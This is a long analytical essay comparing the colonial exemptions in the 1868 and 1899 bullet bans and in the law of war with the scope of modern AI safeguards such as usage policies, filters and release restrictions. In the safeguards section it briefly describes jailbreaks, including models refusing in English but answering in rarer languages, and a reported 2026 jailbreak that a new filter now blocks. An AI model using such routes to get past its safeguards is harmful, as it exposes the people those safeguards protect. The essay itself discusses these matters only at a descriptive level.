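# Whom AI Safeguards Protect: Restraint Limited to an In-Group, from Colonial Weapons Bans to AI Use Limits

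## How a rule of restraint can protect some people and not others

A restraint norm is a shared rule, legal or not, that people should not use a certain weapon or engage in a certain practice. Examples include the international ban on chemical weapons and a software company's rule that customers may not design bombs with its products. Such a rule can forbid something cruel and still leave some people exposed to it. In 1868 a group of states renounced small explosive projectiles in wars with one another but intentionally left out colonial warfare, according to *How international humanitarian law develops* (2022). In 1899 the Hague Peace Conference prohibited bullets that expand on impact. According to the Hoover Institution, many colonial powers then argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations.

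Companies and governments now write rules of restraint for artificial intelligence. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people using an AI system for harm. Some safeguards are meant to protect a particular group. For example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both sought terms with the US military against surveillance of Americans. The main question is whether such safeguards repeat the older pattern of restraint limited to an in-group or only look like it.

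### Four questions about scope

The scope of a rule consists of the people it binds, the people it protects, and the places and situations in which it applies.

The people a rule binds can differ from the people it protects (its protected group). People often confuse the two groups because they overlap in everyday rules. A red light, for example, binds drivers and keeps them safe. In war, a rule binds an army but mostly protects people on the other side. An AI company's rules bind its customers, but the person a customer wants to track may never have heard of the company.

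Whether a rule protects someone can depend on the situation, because much of the law of war applies only once fighting reaches a legal threshold. Some weapons rules have no such threshold. For example, states that have joined the treaties against chemical weapons or anti-personnel mines may not stockpile them even in peacetime.

A rule may protect people only in certain places or wherever they are. The child-safety rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* cover anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". Broad coverage on three of the questions does not make up for narrow coverage on the fourth. For example, if a government forbids its army to torture anyone, in peace or war, but only on home soil, the army can still torture people in a prison abroad.

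### Written limits, inherited limits and limits in practice

Suppose a government bans its police from hiding listening devices in homes, because nobody can speak freely at home while the police may be listening. A foreigner rents a room in the capital. The ban could fail to protect this lodger in three ways.

The ban might cover "the home of any citizen". This is a written limit, meaning that the rule itself states whom it protects.

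The ban might instead cover any home where a hidden device "would breach the Privacy Act". This wording names no group, but the Privacy Act was written forty years earlier for citizens only, so the lodger is as exposed as before. This is an inherited limit, one that a rule takes on by referring to a law that already contains it. A reader has to look up the Act to find it. An inherited limit can also change while the rule's own text stays the same. If the legislature extends the Act to all residents, the ban will cover them too.

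Finally, the ban might cover "any home" and be intended to cover every home, but inspectors act only on complaints, and the complaint form exists only in a language the lodger cannot read. After a few years the police know that nobody checks on rooms let to foreigners. This is a limit in practice, meaning unequal protection under a rule whose wording covers everyone. It is the hardest kind to prove because the wording does not show it. Someone has to compare how the police treat similar homes and then rule out other explanations for any difference.

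Each limit calls for its own repair. Deleting the word "citizen" would do nothing for a lodger whose trouble is the complaint form.

Real documents mix these kinds of limit. Anthropic's policy bans violations of privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". This clause has an inherited limit, because it protects people more in countries with strong privacy statutes than in countries with none. The next item on the same list reduces the effect of that limit by banning the collection or misuse of private information without permission, regardless of statute.

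### The legal terms

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs. Under its rules, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The parties may still choose to grant a right to all states, and the law then presumes that outsiders assent. So a treaty that benefits only its members reflects, at least in part, a choice by the states that wrote it. A people without a recognised state is worse placed than an outside state, since it cannot join as an ordinary party.

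Older weapons treaties often contained a reciprocity clause, which made their rules binding only towards others who had accepted them. Modern treaty law has partly moved away from that idea. A state may normally suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches it, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not allow this for provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties.

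Customary law forms without a signed agreement, from what states generally do out of a sense of legal right or duty rather than habit. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. A treaty rule can become custom and then bind states that never joined the treaty. A state that objected openly and persistently while the custom was forming can remain exempt. Private companies' conduct does not count as the practice that creates custom, so a rule adopted by every AI developer in the world would not by itself create new international law.

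The law of war also sorts conflicts into two types and protects people much more fully in one than in the other. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with promoting this law, explains the distinction in *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024). An international armed conflict exists when one state uses armed force against another, even in a minor skirmish. A non-international armed conflict involves at least one organised non-state armed group, and the violence must reach a certain intensity. Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum protections for every non-international conflict, but these are far less extensive than the rules for wars between states.

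As a narrow exception, a war against colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime counts as international if the state has joined the First Additional Protocol of 1977 and the people's representatives make a formal declaration. No central authority classifies conflicts, so a government fighting a rebellion decides for itself, at least at first, which rules restrain it.

### How AI safeguards work, and who can change them

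A contract term is a promise between a company and one customer, and ordinarily both must agree to change it. The people it protects are usually not parties to the contract and may never see it, so it is hard for them to object to a breach. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The lawful-use standard is a broader term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits. Michael Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the Pentagon attacked Anthropic for resisting "all lawful purposes" wording. Any such term inherits the law's limits, so it protects citizens better than foreigners wherever the law does.

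A usage policy is a company's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. The company alone writes the policy and can change it. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits anything to its products, and the company can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user who breaks it. Revisions can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. After users complained that a blanket restriction on political content was blocking policy research and civic education, Anthropic replaced it with narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting.

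Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by scoring its answers, and adjusting its internal parameters so that refusing becomes more likely. Because this training produces a tendency and the model does not check requests against a list, it may turn down a request in English and answer the same request in a language that was rare in its training. Changing the tendency takes further training, which the developer can do. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone with the skill and computing power can do it too. Ordinary users cannot retrain the model, but some find a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks completely.

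A filter is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. The company can replace it without retraining the model, and can set it differently for different customers. Anthropic, for example, lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted filters. Governments also influence filters indirectly. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak, but relented after the company agreed to steps against misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). A new filter now blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99 per cent of tested attempts, the business site American Companies reported.

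A regional release decision determines where and to whom a company offers a model. The company normally makes this decision, but a government can take it over. Anthropic keeps a list of supported regions and forbids users to pass access to anyone outside them. The June order, sent by letter from the Commerce Secretary, covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic understood the order to include foreign nationals living in America and its own foreign staff, and it shut both models off for everyone. Froman judged that sorting users by nationality at short notice would have been nearly impossible. The controls ended on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

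That order explicitly divided people by nationality, but it determined who could use the model, not whom its safeguards protected. Someone in Ohio with access to Fable 5 could still have targeted a person in Lagos without it. A filter that blocks help with hacking works the same way wherever the victim lives, unless someone builds it to do otherwise.

### When a narrow scope is justified

Nearly every rule leaves some people out, and often there is nothing wrong with that. But if the rule's stated reason applies equally to the people left out, excluding them needs a separate justification. That reason is usually given in a preamble or an announcement. Lawyers already consider it when they read treaties, because the Vienna Convention requires them to interpret a treaty in the light of its "object and purpose" and to take its preamble into account.

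Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an AI assistant in two neighbouring countries. In the northern country, a common painkiller comes in tablets of double strength, and customers have overdosed by following advice meant for the weaker tablet. The chain blocks dosage advice on that drug in the north and allows it in the south. Southern customers lack this protection, but limiting it to the north is justified because the stronger tablet isn't sold in the south.

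Suppose a company forbids customers to use its model to find people hiding from a violent partner, because a person who is found may be killed. The company applies this ban only when the person in hiding lives in its home country. People abroad face the same danger, so the company needs another reason to exclude them. It might argue that it cannot check foreign records and so cannot tell a stalker from a court officer. But that would be a reason to restrict foreign searches more, rather than to allow them.

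Jurisdiction, the most common defence of protecting some people and not others, explains why a parliament's laws do not bind foreign companies in other countries, where it cannot send inspectors. It does not explain why the parliament's own officials may do to foreigners what they may not do to citizens. Defending that difference requires another argument, perhaps about the needs of foreign intelligence or what rival states do in return, and such an argument may succeed.

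The test has a weakness, because whoever writes the rule also writes the reason for it. A government could ban the use of listening devices on citizens "to uphold the constitutional rights of citizens". The reason would fit the limit perfectly, but the government could still listen to a foreign lodger. The dispute would then be about whether citizenship should matter for that particular harm, which the test cannot decide.

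### What would count against the comparison

The colonial exemption treated colonised peoples as outside the limits that applied between recognised states. It looks bad by the test above, because the 1899 ban was meant to prevent unnecessary suffering, and an expanding bullet causes the same wounds whoever the victim is. An AI safeguard would be a real parallel only if it left people exposed to a harm it was meant to prevent, and did so because of who they are.

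The most direct evidence against such a limit in AI would be safeguards that cover everyone in their wording and also work for everyone. Anthropic's general policy already goes a good way on wording. Its bans on weapons design, incitement and tracking people without their consent don't mention nationality, and it separately forbids discrimination by national origin. Wording cannot rule out a limit in practice, so tests of how models behave matter too. If refusals did not vary with the target's nationality, or varied in no consistent direction, the comparison would be much weaker on that point.

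The comparison would also weaken if the gaps followed real differences in risk, as with the painkiller, or if the people left out had effective protection from their own laws. The June order lasted less than three weeks and cut off Americans along with everyone else, so it poorly matches an exclusion that colonial powers defended as a settled principle. Covert surveillance can lead to a death, but it does not injure people directly as a bullet does, so even a structurally sound comparison could mislead about the scale of harm.

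Evidence on the other side would be a rule written by people who knew that its reason also applied to outsiders but excluded them anyway, without further argument. The answer may differ between safeguards. A surveillance clause in a military contract could closely fit the colonial pattern, while a decision about where to sell a chatbot might not fit it at all.

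## The bullet bans of 1868 and 1899 and the peoples they left out

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a rifle bullet that exploded on impact. It was meant to blow up ammunition wagons, and the first version went off only against something hard, such as a wooden case. An 1867 version also exploded in soft tissue, according to Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*. The Russian government feared that soldiers would fire it at men and horses, and in 1868 Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to give up such bullets. Delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg that autumn and agreed on the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, usually known as the St Petersburg Declaration.

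The signatories argued in a preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. They concluded that using a weapon that uselessly adds to the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, exceeds this aim and is therefore "contrary to the laws of humanity". This reasoning applies equally to any wounded man, whichever government he fights for and even if he has none.

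### How the clauses work

The promise that follows is narrower than the reasoning. The parties "engage mutually to renounce, in case of war among themselves" any projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries a fulminating or inflammable substance. The weight limit separates rifle bullets from artillery shells, which the delegates meant to keep. Because the promise covers only wars "among themselves," a party could still make and store explosive bullets and fire them at anyone who had not signed.

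A reciprocity clause then repeats the restriction. The engagement binds only the parties, only "in case of war between two or more of themselves", and does not apply to anyone who has not joined. Without this clause, a lawyer might have argued from the humane preamble that the parties meant to protect outsiders too.

The treaty also has a general participation clause. If two parties are at war and a state outside the treaty joins either side, the treaty stops binding them from that moment.

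The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 copied this design. The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* bans such bullets in one sentence, giving as an example those whose hard envelope does not entirely cover the core. A reciprocity clause follows, making the declaration binding only "in the case of a war between two or more" of the parties, and then a general participation clause, under which the declaration lapses when a non-party joins one of the belligerents. The signatories offered no new reasons for the ban and described themselves as inspired by the sentiments of 1868.

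When Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, each was bound not to fire expanding bullets at the other. Russia had signed the declaration in 1899 and Japan had joined in October 1900, according to the list in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). But Japan was allied with Britain, which had not yet joined. If Britain had entered the war, the ban would have lapsed for everyone under the clauses, and Russian and Japanese troops could have used expanding bullets even on each other.

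This clause has a military justification. Without it, a Russian army facing a mixed force would have had to follow the ban when firing at the Japanese, while the British next to them fired whatever they liked. No government wanted to accept that handicap. But the clause also made the ban weakest in large coalition wars, where it would have protected the most people.

The declaration would not have bound either side in a new war between Italy and Ethiopia, because only Italy had joined, in September 1900. Ethiopia was an independent state that had beaten an Italian army in 1896, but it had no delegates at The Hague and was not on the 1907 list. On paper this exclusion was even-handed, since Ethiopian troops would have been as free as Italian ones to use the banned bullets. Any state outside the declaration could also end its exclusion by sending the Dutch government written notice that it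 was joining.

Colonial armies most often fought the third kind of war. The Netherlands was one of the main sponsors of the 1899 ban while its troops were fighting a long war of conquest in Aceh, in northern Sumatra. The ban did not apply there because the Acehnese were not a party to the declaration. They could not join it, because only "Powers" could and the Dutch government regarded Aceh as its own territory.

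Neither declaration mentions colonies or race. The closest wording is in the opening of the 1868 preamble, which describes the meeting as one about war "between civilized nations". Both texts still limit their scope in writing, since each states that it applies only to wars between parties, but a reader has to know who could become a party to see whom that excluded.

Protection depended on the war a man was fighting in, not simply on his skin colour. The signatories of 1899 included Persia, Siam, Mexico and the Ottoman Empire, and China joined in 1904. The ban would have protected a Senegalese soldier fighting for France against Germany, but not if he had gone home and taken up arms against French rule. Trobec thinks the reciprocity clause of 1868 partly reflects the racial biases of the time. That seems fair, though the bias worked through the recognition of states. European governments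 decided which peoples had states, and they had refused to recognise many states or had destroyed them by conquest.

### Whether the exclusion was deliberate

At least one government insisted on the reciprocity clause in 1868, though such clauses can be routine drafting. The historian Scott Keefer found in the British diplomatic correspondence that the government authorised its delegate to sign only after confirming that the declaration would rest on reciprocity and would not apply to Central Asia. Russia was expanding there, and Britain was guarding the approaches to India. Keefer believes that both delegations wanted the clause so that they could keep using the weapon against non-European enemies. He concludes, in a passage that Trobec quotes, that the rule ignored "the mass of humanity outside its protection".

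Keefer compares the 1868 ban with the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers and those who cared for them and had no explicit reciprocity clause. He argues that if the diplomats of 1868 had really believed that explosive bullets caused needless injury, they would have had no reason to add such a clause to their ban. The comparison is useful but proves less than he wants, because colonised peoples were outsiders to the Geneva Convention even without the clause and had no clear claim under it. It does show that states of that decade knew how to write a humanitarian treaty without stating whom it excluded.

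He also claims, more broadly, that the declaration cannot reasonably count as humanitarian at all. One could reply that a government may sincerely think a weapon cruel and still refuse to give it up while an enemy keeps it. That would justify a reciprocity clause between Russia and, say, a European state that had refused to sign. It does not justify the colonial case, because the peoples of Central Asia had no explosive bullets, and the clause protected Russia's advantage over them.

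The idea that a weapon is wrong only when used on one's own kind may be much older than the declarations. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a church assembly in Rome, issued a canon condemning the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Many writers have read it as an early weapons ban that did not protect non-Christians. Others doubt that it concerned war and suggest that it was aimed at dangerous shooting contests. Christian armies also kept shooting crossbows at one another, so the canon is at best an uncertain precedent for the declarations.

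### The dum-dum bullet

By the 1890s European armies had adopted smaller-bore rifles. The new smokeless powder put more force on the bullet, so manufacturers enclosed its soft lead core in a hard metal jacket. A jacketed bullet tended to keep its shape and pass straight through a body. British veterans of the 1895 Chitral campaign, on India's north-west frontier, complained that the bullet of their new Lee-Metford rifle did not stop a determined attacker.

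The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet whose jacket left a little lead exposed at the tip. The lead spread on impact, so the bullet released more energy inside the body and made a larger wound. Trobec describes jagged, torn injuries with heavy damage to bone. British forces used expanding bullets in India and then in the Sudan, where they destroyed the Mahdist army at Omdurman in 1898. Reports of the wounds caused an outcry in Europe.

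Much of the medical evidence came from Paul von Bruns, a professor of surgery at Tübingen in Germany. He fired bullets with exposed lead tips into animal carcasses and found that they did terrible damage. His report, published in 1898, gave the campaign against the dum-dum its scientific authority. The surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch of Kiel then appealed to the delegates at The Hague to ban such bullets. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, quotes the appeal, in which Esmarch called their use "perhaps, excusable in a war with fanatical barbarians" but said he would deeply regret seeing them in European wars. So one of the best-known advocates of the ban accepted the colonial exemption before the debate had started.

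The new bullet caused a familiar kind of wound, because the soft lead bullets that soldiers fired before jackets came in also flattened in the body. Sweden proposed a ban on soft lead bullets at a conference in Brussels in 1874, but the proposal failed because most continental armies used them and replacing them would have cost too much. By 1899 those armies had switched to jacketed bullets for their own reasons. Trobec concludes that a ban became possible only after this change. By then, Britain was also the only major power that would have to give anything up.

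### The debate at The Hague

The Swiss delegate, Colonel Künzli, raised the subject in the military subcommission, although it was not on Russia's programme for the conference. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands said his government had instructed him to demand a formal ban on dum-dums. Major General Sir John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, answered that the dum-dum was an ordinary bullet.

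On 31 May the subcommission voted on a Russian text, amended by France, that was almost identical in wording to the final declaration. Ardagh defended his vote against it by distinguishing two kinds of enemy. *The Two Hague Conferences* (Hull, 1908) summarises his speech from the official minutes. In civilised warfare, Ardagh said, a soldier hit by a small bullet withdraws to an ambulance. A "savage" hit two or three times keeps advancing, he said, and cuts off your head before anyone has time to explain to him that he is violating the decisions of the Hague conference. Britain therefore wanted to be free to use effective bullets against such people.

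Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, called the distinction contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. "Both the savage and the civilized enemy are men," he said, adding that both deserved the same treatment. The chairman, Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, said he believed the subcommission agreed that no distinction should be made between enemies. The text then passed by nineteen votes to one. Austria-Hungary abstained because it preferred its own broader formula.

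Raffalovich's reply is the clearest statement in the debate that the reason for the ban applied to everyone. But the declaration his side then adopted did not treat the "savage" enemy equally, because its reciprocity clause made almost the same distinction Ardagh had asked for, without the insulting language.

Ardagh returned to the subject on 22 June before the full committee on armaments, in a longer and more technical speech that Holls (1900) prints in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. He said that a man in one of Britain's small wars in India had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital with five jacketed bullets through him. After Omdurman, he said, most of the wounded men who had escaped had wounds from small British bullets, while the larger bullets of the Egyptian troops had stopped those they hit. If the British troops there were firing expanding ammunition, as later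 accounts have it, this example gives his argument little support. He added that the dum-dum struck harder than a fully jacketed bullet but less hard than the wide lead bullets of older British rifles, which nobody had objected to as inhumane.

Ardagh also attacked the Tübingen evidence. In von Bruns's bullet the lead stuck out about one diameter beyond the jacket, far more than in a dum-dum. Ardagh agreed that its effects were "frightful" but insisted that they were no evidence about a bullet built differently. The objection is sound, because von Bruns had not tested the bullet that the conference was condemning, although Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian military delegate, had argued that the two were similar. Two days later The Spectator, a British weekly, called the experiments "entirely misleading" and complained that every delegation outside the English-speaking world had voted against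 the British bullet. But the objection does not show that the dum-dum was harmless. It had been designed to wound more severely than the bullet it replaced, and Ardagh's own case for it depended on that.

Britain's one ally was Captain Crozier of the United States, who thought it a mistake to ban bullets by how they were built. He proposed instead to ban any bullet that inflicted uselessly cruel wounds, beyond what was needed to put a man out of action at once. He warned that banning only expanding bullets might push inventors towards something worse. Opponents replied that his formula was too vague to enforce. The committee adopted the original text by twenty votes to two, and on 21 July the full conference adopted it by twenty-two to two. Portugal abstained both times.

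### Why Britain refused to sign

The usual explanation for Britain's refusal of the 1899 declaration is the one Ardagh gave on 31 May, that Britain wanted the bullet for its colonial wars. Keefer thinks this cannot be right, because the declaration left Britain free to use expanding bullets in those wars. Britain had accepted the same arrangement in 1868, so he argues that it must have refused in 1899 because it wanted to use the bullets against other parties to the declaration, which meant in Europe.

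Holls's account of a meeting on 8 July supports him. Jonkheer van Karnebeek, a Dutch delegate who was in the majority with Raffalovich, was writing the committee's report. He met the British delegates at the Hotel des Indes to try to win them over, and suggested attaching the ban to the St Petersburg Declaration. He offered the colonial exemption as a reason to sign, pointing out that the declaration bound only its members and so did not apply to "the savage warfare in which Great Britain and other States were frequently engaged". He added that Dutch troops were quite satisfied with jacketed bullets in such wars, because these could reach enemies sheltering behind stockades and in jungle.

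The British still refused to accept the text. Lord Pauncefote, who led their delegation, said his instructions did not allow it. Ardagh said that responsible officers doubted whether the jacketed bullet could stop "a charge of cavalry or a rush of fanatics". He may well have meant European cavalry.

A memorandum that Ardagh sent to London in mid-June is stronger evidence. He wrote that there was some reason to doubt that the existing English bullet met the requirements of "even civilized warfare". "But for this doubt, I should have been content" to accept the restriction as a supplement to the 1868 treaty, he wrote, an arrangement that would have left out "savage warfare". Although Ardagh had told the conference about swordsmen cutting off heads, he told his own government that colonial wars were not the obstacle.

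According to Hansard, the Irish MP Michael Davitt asked in Parliament on 11 July 1899 about the Mark IV, a bullet that the army was issuing to troops in South Africa. George Wyndham, a war minister, replied that it had been the service bullet of the whole British army since February 1898. Pressed on whether it expanded like a dum-dum, he conceded that one aim of the design was a calibre "greater later on than when it leaves the muzzle". Less than three weeks earlier, Ardagh had told the conference that the English army's bullet was completely jacketed. Some units may still have had the older ammunition, but Ardagh had left the delegates with the impression that expanding bullets were peculiar to India, when they were standard issue across the British army.

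In a public speech on 22 June, Ardagh explained at length how the dum-dum differed from the Tübingen bullet, but he did not mention Britain's home-produced expanding bullets. Keefer therefore overreaches on one detail when he writes that Ardagh kept quiet about the difference because the home-produced bullets had effects like those at Tübingen and he did not want to draw attention to them.

A more serious difficulty is that a reciprocal ban might have hampered Britain's colonial wars after all. A battalion could be in England one year and on the Indian frontier the next. To use expanding bullets in only one kind of war, the army would have needed two kinds of cartridge and a reliable way of keeping them apart. Chas notes that two British writers of the time, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, dismissed as absurd the idea of arming troops differently against "savage races". The clause alone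 therefore does not prove Keefer's case, because an army that wanted a single bullet for all its wars would also have opposed the ban. His argument depends on the memorandum, in which Ardagh says he would have accepted the restriction if he had been confident in the existing bullet for a European war.

Britain also had reason to worry about its reputation, because once nearly every other power had condemned the bullet as inhumane, using it on anyone would look bad, even if the clause permitted it. Keefer mentions this fear but treats it as secondary, though later events suggest it was realistic. In 1907 Sir Edmond Elles, a British military delegate, wrote that although Britain had refused to sign the declaration, the government had found it "necessary to abolish the Dum-Dum and Mark IV bullets" because of it. He gave this as an example of public opinion bringing reluctant states into line.

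The historians Maartje Abbenhuis, Branka Bogdan and Emma Wordsworth give race and empire a larger role in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (2022). Trobec relies on their account of how the small jacketed bullet came to count as "humanitarian", which made the expanding bullet look like a step backwards. Britain justified the expanding bullet by claiming that "fanatic savages" did not fall when a bullet hit them. On this view, the belief that some people needed to be shot with a more damaging bullet had shaped the weapon before any diplomat discussed it, so where Britain planned to use it is only part of the history. Keefer's evidence does not contradict that, because an army can design a bullet around a racial theory and then decide that it would be useful in Europe as well.

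Britain probably had several reasons, and Ardagh seems to have thought doubt about European war was the decisive one. Those reasons made little difference to the peoples outside the treaty. Britain did not have to win an exemption for colonial war, because the 1868 model already contained one and van Karnebeek was ready to point it out. The delegates at The Hague were arguing over whether Britain could keep its bullet for use against the other powers represented there.

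### The Boer War and British accession

War broke out in October 1899 between Britain and two republics in southern Africa, the South African Republic and the Orange Free State. Their citizens, the Boers, were mostly descendants of Dutch and other European settlers. The declaration bound neither side, because Britain had not signed it and the republics had no delegates at The Hague. The Boers were white Christian farmers with their own governments, but they had no more protection under it than the Mahdists at Omdurman. Each side accused the other of using expanding bullets.

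The war also weakened the theory behind the dum-dum. According to Chas, a British newspaper claimed in 1899 that Boers hit by Lee-Metford bullets did not notice they had been hit until long afterwards. Officers had brought back the same complaint from the Indian frontier, where they had attributed it to fanaticism. If it was true of Boer farmers too, the problem was the bullet's small size and had little to do with the character of the person it hit.

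By the second Hague conference in 1907, Britain had a Liberal government that wanted the country to be seen as a supporter of arms control. But its military advisers recommended signing only if the ban was universal, because they feared facing an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power. The United States tried again to replace the ban with a general rule against unnecessarily cruel bullets, and Beernaert ruled the proposal out because it was not on the programme. According to the UK Treaty Series, Portugal joined the declaration on 29 August and Britain on 30 August. Hull observes that this left the American delegation alone in its view.

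Britain joined the declaration with its reciprocity and general participation clauses intact. It could no longer use expanding bullets in a war with Germany, Persia or Siam unless a state outside the declaration joined the war. The declaration did not prohibit Britain from using them against the peoples of India's north-west frontier, whom it had designed the bullet to stop.

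## How colonial wars were classed as outside the law of war

Even without a reciprocity clause, a government could accept a rule of war and avoid applying it in a colonial war by classifying its opponent, or the fighting, as something the rule did not cover. One such argument was that a tribe was not a state, so a campaign against it was not a war and bombing its villages was police work. Lawyers and officials made arguments of this kind from the mid-nineteenth century until the 1930s, although some of their colleagues disagreed.

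### The standard of civilisation

Most European international lawyers of the period saw international law as the law of a limited group of "civilised" states. The first edition of Lassa Oppenheim's textbook *International Law* (1906), quoted in Giladi's *The Phoenix of Colonial War* (2017), describes a "Family of Nations" made up of "only civilised, although not necessarily Christian, States". In 1883 the Edinburgh professor James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, and thought only civilised states deserved full recognition.

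Historians call the test for entry into international society the standard of civilisation. Gerrit Gong reconstructed it in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). A state had to protect the lives and property of foreigners, have a government capable of defending itself, maintain diplomatic relations and obey international law, including the laws of war. No court or office administered the test, so existing members could change the requirements. In 1895 a British magazine declared that Japan was still "on probation", although Japan had already joined the Geneva Convention.

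The usual argument for excluding "savages" from the laws of war rested on reciprocity. An army gives up an advantage by sparing prisoners because it expects the enemy to spare its own captured soldiers. "Savages" supposedly would never do the same, so nobody owed them restraint. According to *Regular War, Irregulars, and Savages* (2021), lawyers concluded that even well-established European norms, such as accepting surrender and not deliberately attacking women and children, did not apply in colonial wars.

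Some colonial enemies killed their prisoners, but supporters of the doctrine made predictions about how whole peoples would behave and seldom checked them. The Saturday Review, a London weekly, remarked in 1865 that Maori fighters in New Zealand followed principles close to those of the Geneva Convention. An enemy's cruelty also could not explain why soldiers might kill children, who had broken no rule.

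The lawyer Frédéric Mégret argues in *From "Savages" to "Unlawful Combatants"* (2006) that this exclusion was part of the law's design. In his account, European lawyers built the laws of war around an ideal soldier who wore a uniform, obeyed officers and fought openly for a state. They defined him by contrast with an "other", the "savage" who fought without limits. Colonised peoples later gained formal protection, but the ideal soldier remained the standard, and people who fought differently were still excluded. Mégret sees the "unlawful combatant", the US government's label for prisoners it took after the attacks of September 2001, as a later version of the "savage". *‘Unlawful Combatants’* (2014) likewise traces the treatment of these prisoners to exclusions already in the law, rather than to a category politicians had invented.

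The ideal of the soldier also excluded some Europeans. In 1870 German troops shot French civilians who had taken up arms without uniforms, so a rule about how people fight is not always a rule about race. According to *Lawless Wars of Empire?* (2018), Mégret treats the idea of including non-Western peoples in the law of war as marginal and mostly theoretical. If officials acted on that idea, his account is too simple.

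### Officials who thought the law applied

In *Civilising Violence*, Szabla (2023) studied what British ministers, governors and journalists said about colonial wars between 1850 and 1900. He found that many of them assumed the laws of war applied and argued about what those laws required.

In 1855 Stephen Hill, the governor of Sierra Leone, sent an expedition against a Moriah town over an unpaid debt. His troops destroyed the town, ignored a flag of truce at the ruler's residence and took the ruler's chief adviser hostage. The Colonial Secretary, Sir William Molesworth, told Hill that it was "more especially essential" to observe the laws of war towards "uncivilized men". Hill, who kept his job, defended himself by citing the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel on self-defence, and did not claim that the Moriah had no rights.

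In 1869 the New Zealand government offered rewards for two Maori commanders, Titokowaru and Te Kooti, "dead or alive". Lord Granville objected from London that this departed from the usual laws of war. The colony's attorney general, James Prendergast, replied that the Maori had forfeited any right to protection by murder and cannibalism, "if they ever had such a title". Granville still saw no legal justification for the notice, but he wrote that the conflict called for the laws of war "as these laws are applicable to rebels and savages". Szabla infers from this that Granville made no distinction between rebels and savages, but the phrase could also mean that weaker rules applied to both.

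Practice could also differ between neighbouring districts. Sir Bartle Frere, a former commissioner of Sind, compared two parts of India's north-west frontier in a memorandum published in 1878. Troops in Sind had orders to spare the unarmed, pay for food and punish only individual offenders. Troops in Punjab rarely took prisoners, and they burned houses and crops to punish whole tribes. Frere thought it "possible and desirable" to fight frontier tribes by the principles that applied to mountaineers in Europe. He had reason to praise his own district, but his comparison shows that an officer could choose restraint on the same frontier, against similar enemies.

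The best-documented dispute followed the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898. Szabla puts the losses at about 11,000 Mahdists killed and 16,000 wounded, against fewer than fifty British dead. The journalist Ernest Bennett reported that servants and allied Sudanese troops killed wounded men on the field while British officers looked on. He conceded that the Mahdists had never signed the Geneva Convention, but called it "simply monstrous" to conclude that an army could therefore kill the unarmed wounded. The war correspondent Bennet Burleigh answered that the Mahdists slaughtered their prisoners and did not deserve "the most humane laws", but insisted that the British had still treated them "as men, and not as wild beasts".

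In February 1899 the Liberal MP C. P. Scott asked in Parliament whether the government considered the convention's duty to care for the wounded binding in all cases or only towards "civilised enemies". William Brodrick, a Foreign Office minister, said the article was "no doubt applicable in all cases", as far as an army could comply with it. Just over three months later, Ardagh told the Hague conference that fighting people he called savages required a different bullet.

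Szabla shows that the colonial exemption was contested and that British ministers sometimes rejected it. But Brodrick made his statement five months after the battle of Omdurman, too late to protect anyone there, and accompanied it with an assurance that the army had given all possible help. The statement's qualification also left later commanders wide discretion. Many defenders of restraint wanted to make British rule look legitimate, which gave them less reason to press for punishment when troops broke the rules.

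Legal scholars were divided too. The Swiss jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli wrote that "savages are men" and that nobody should deny them human rights. He acknowledged that international law did not yet protect them, and called this a deficiency.

### The Philippines

The United States annexed the Philippines from Spain in 1899 and fought Filipino forces who wanted independence. Major C. J. Crane wrote in 1903 that American officers had faced an enemy "not entitled to the privileges usually granted prisoners of war", whom they could execute without trial. He called Filipinos "the most treacherous people in the world", but he also argued on legal grounds that nearly every Filipino man was "a soldier in disguise" and so a violator of the laws of war.

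Crane was relying on General Orders No. 100, a code that the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in the American Civil War. Article 82 allows captors to deny prisoner-of-war status to men who fight now and then and go home in between, and to treat them like highway robbers or pirates. Lieber wrote it with white Southerners in mind. The Filipinos turned to guerrilla fighting in late 1899, after losing to a better-armed opponent in open battle, which brought a large part of their forces under the article.

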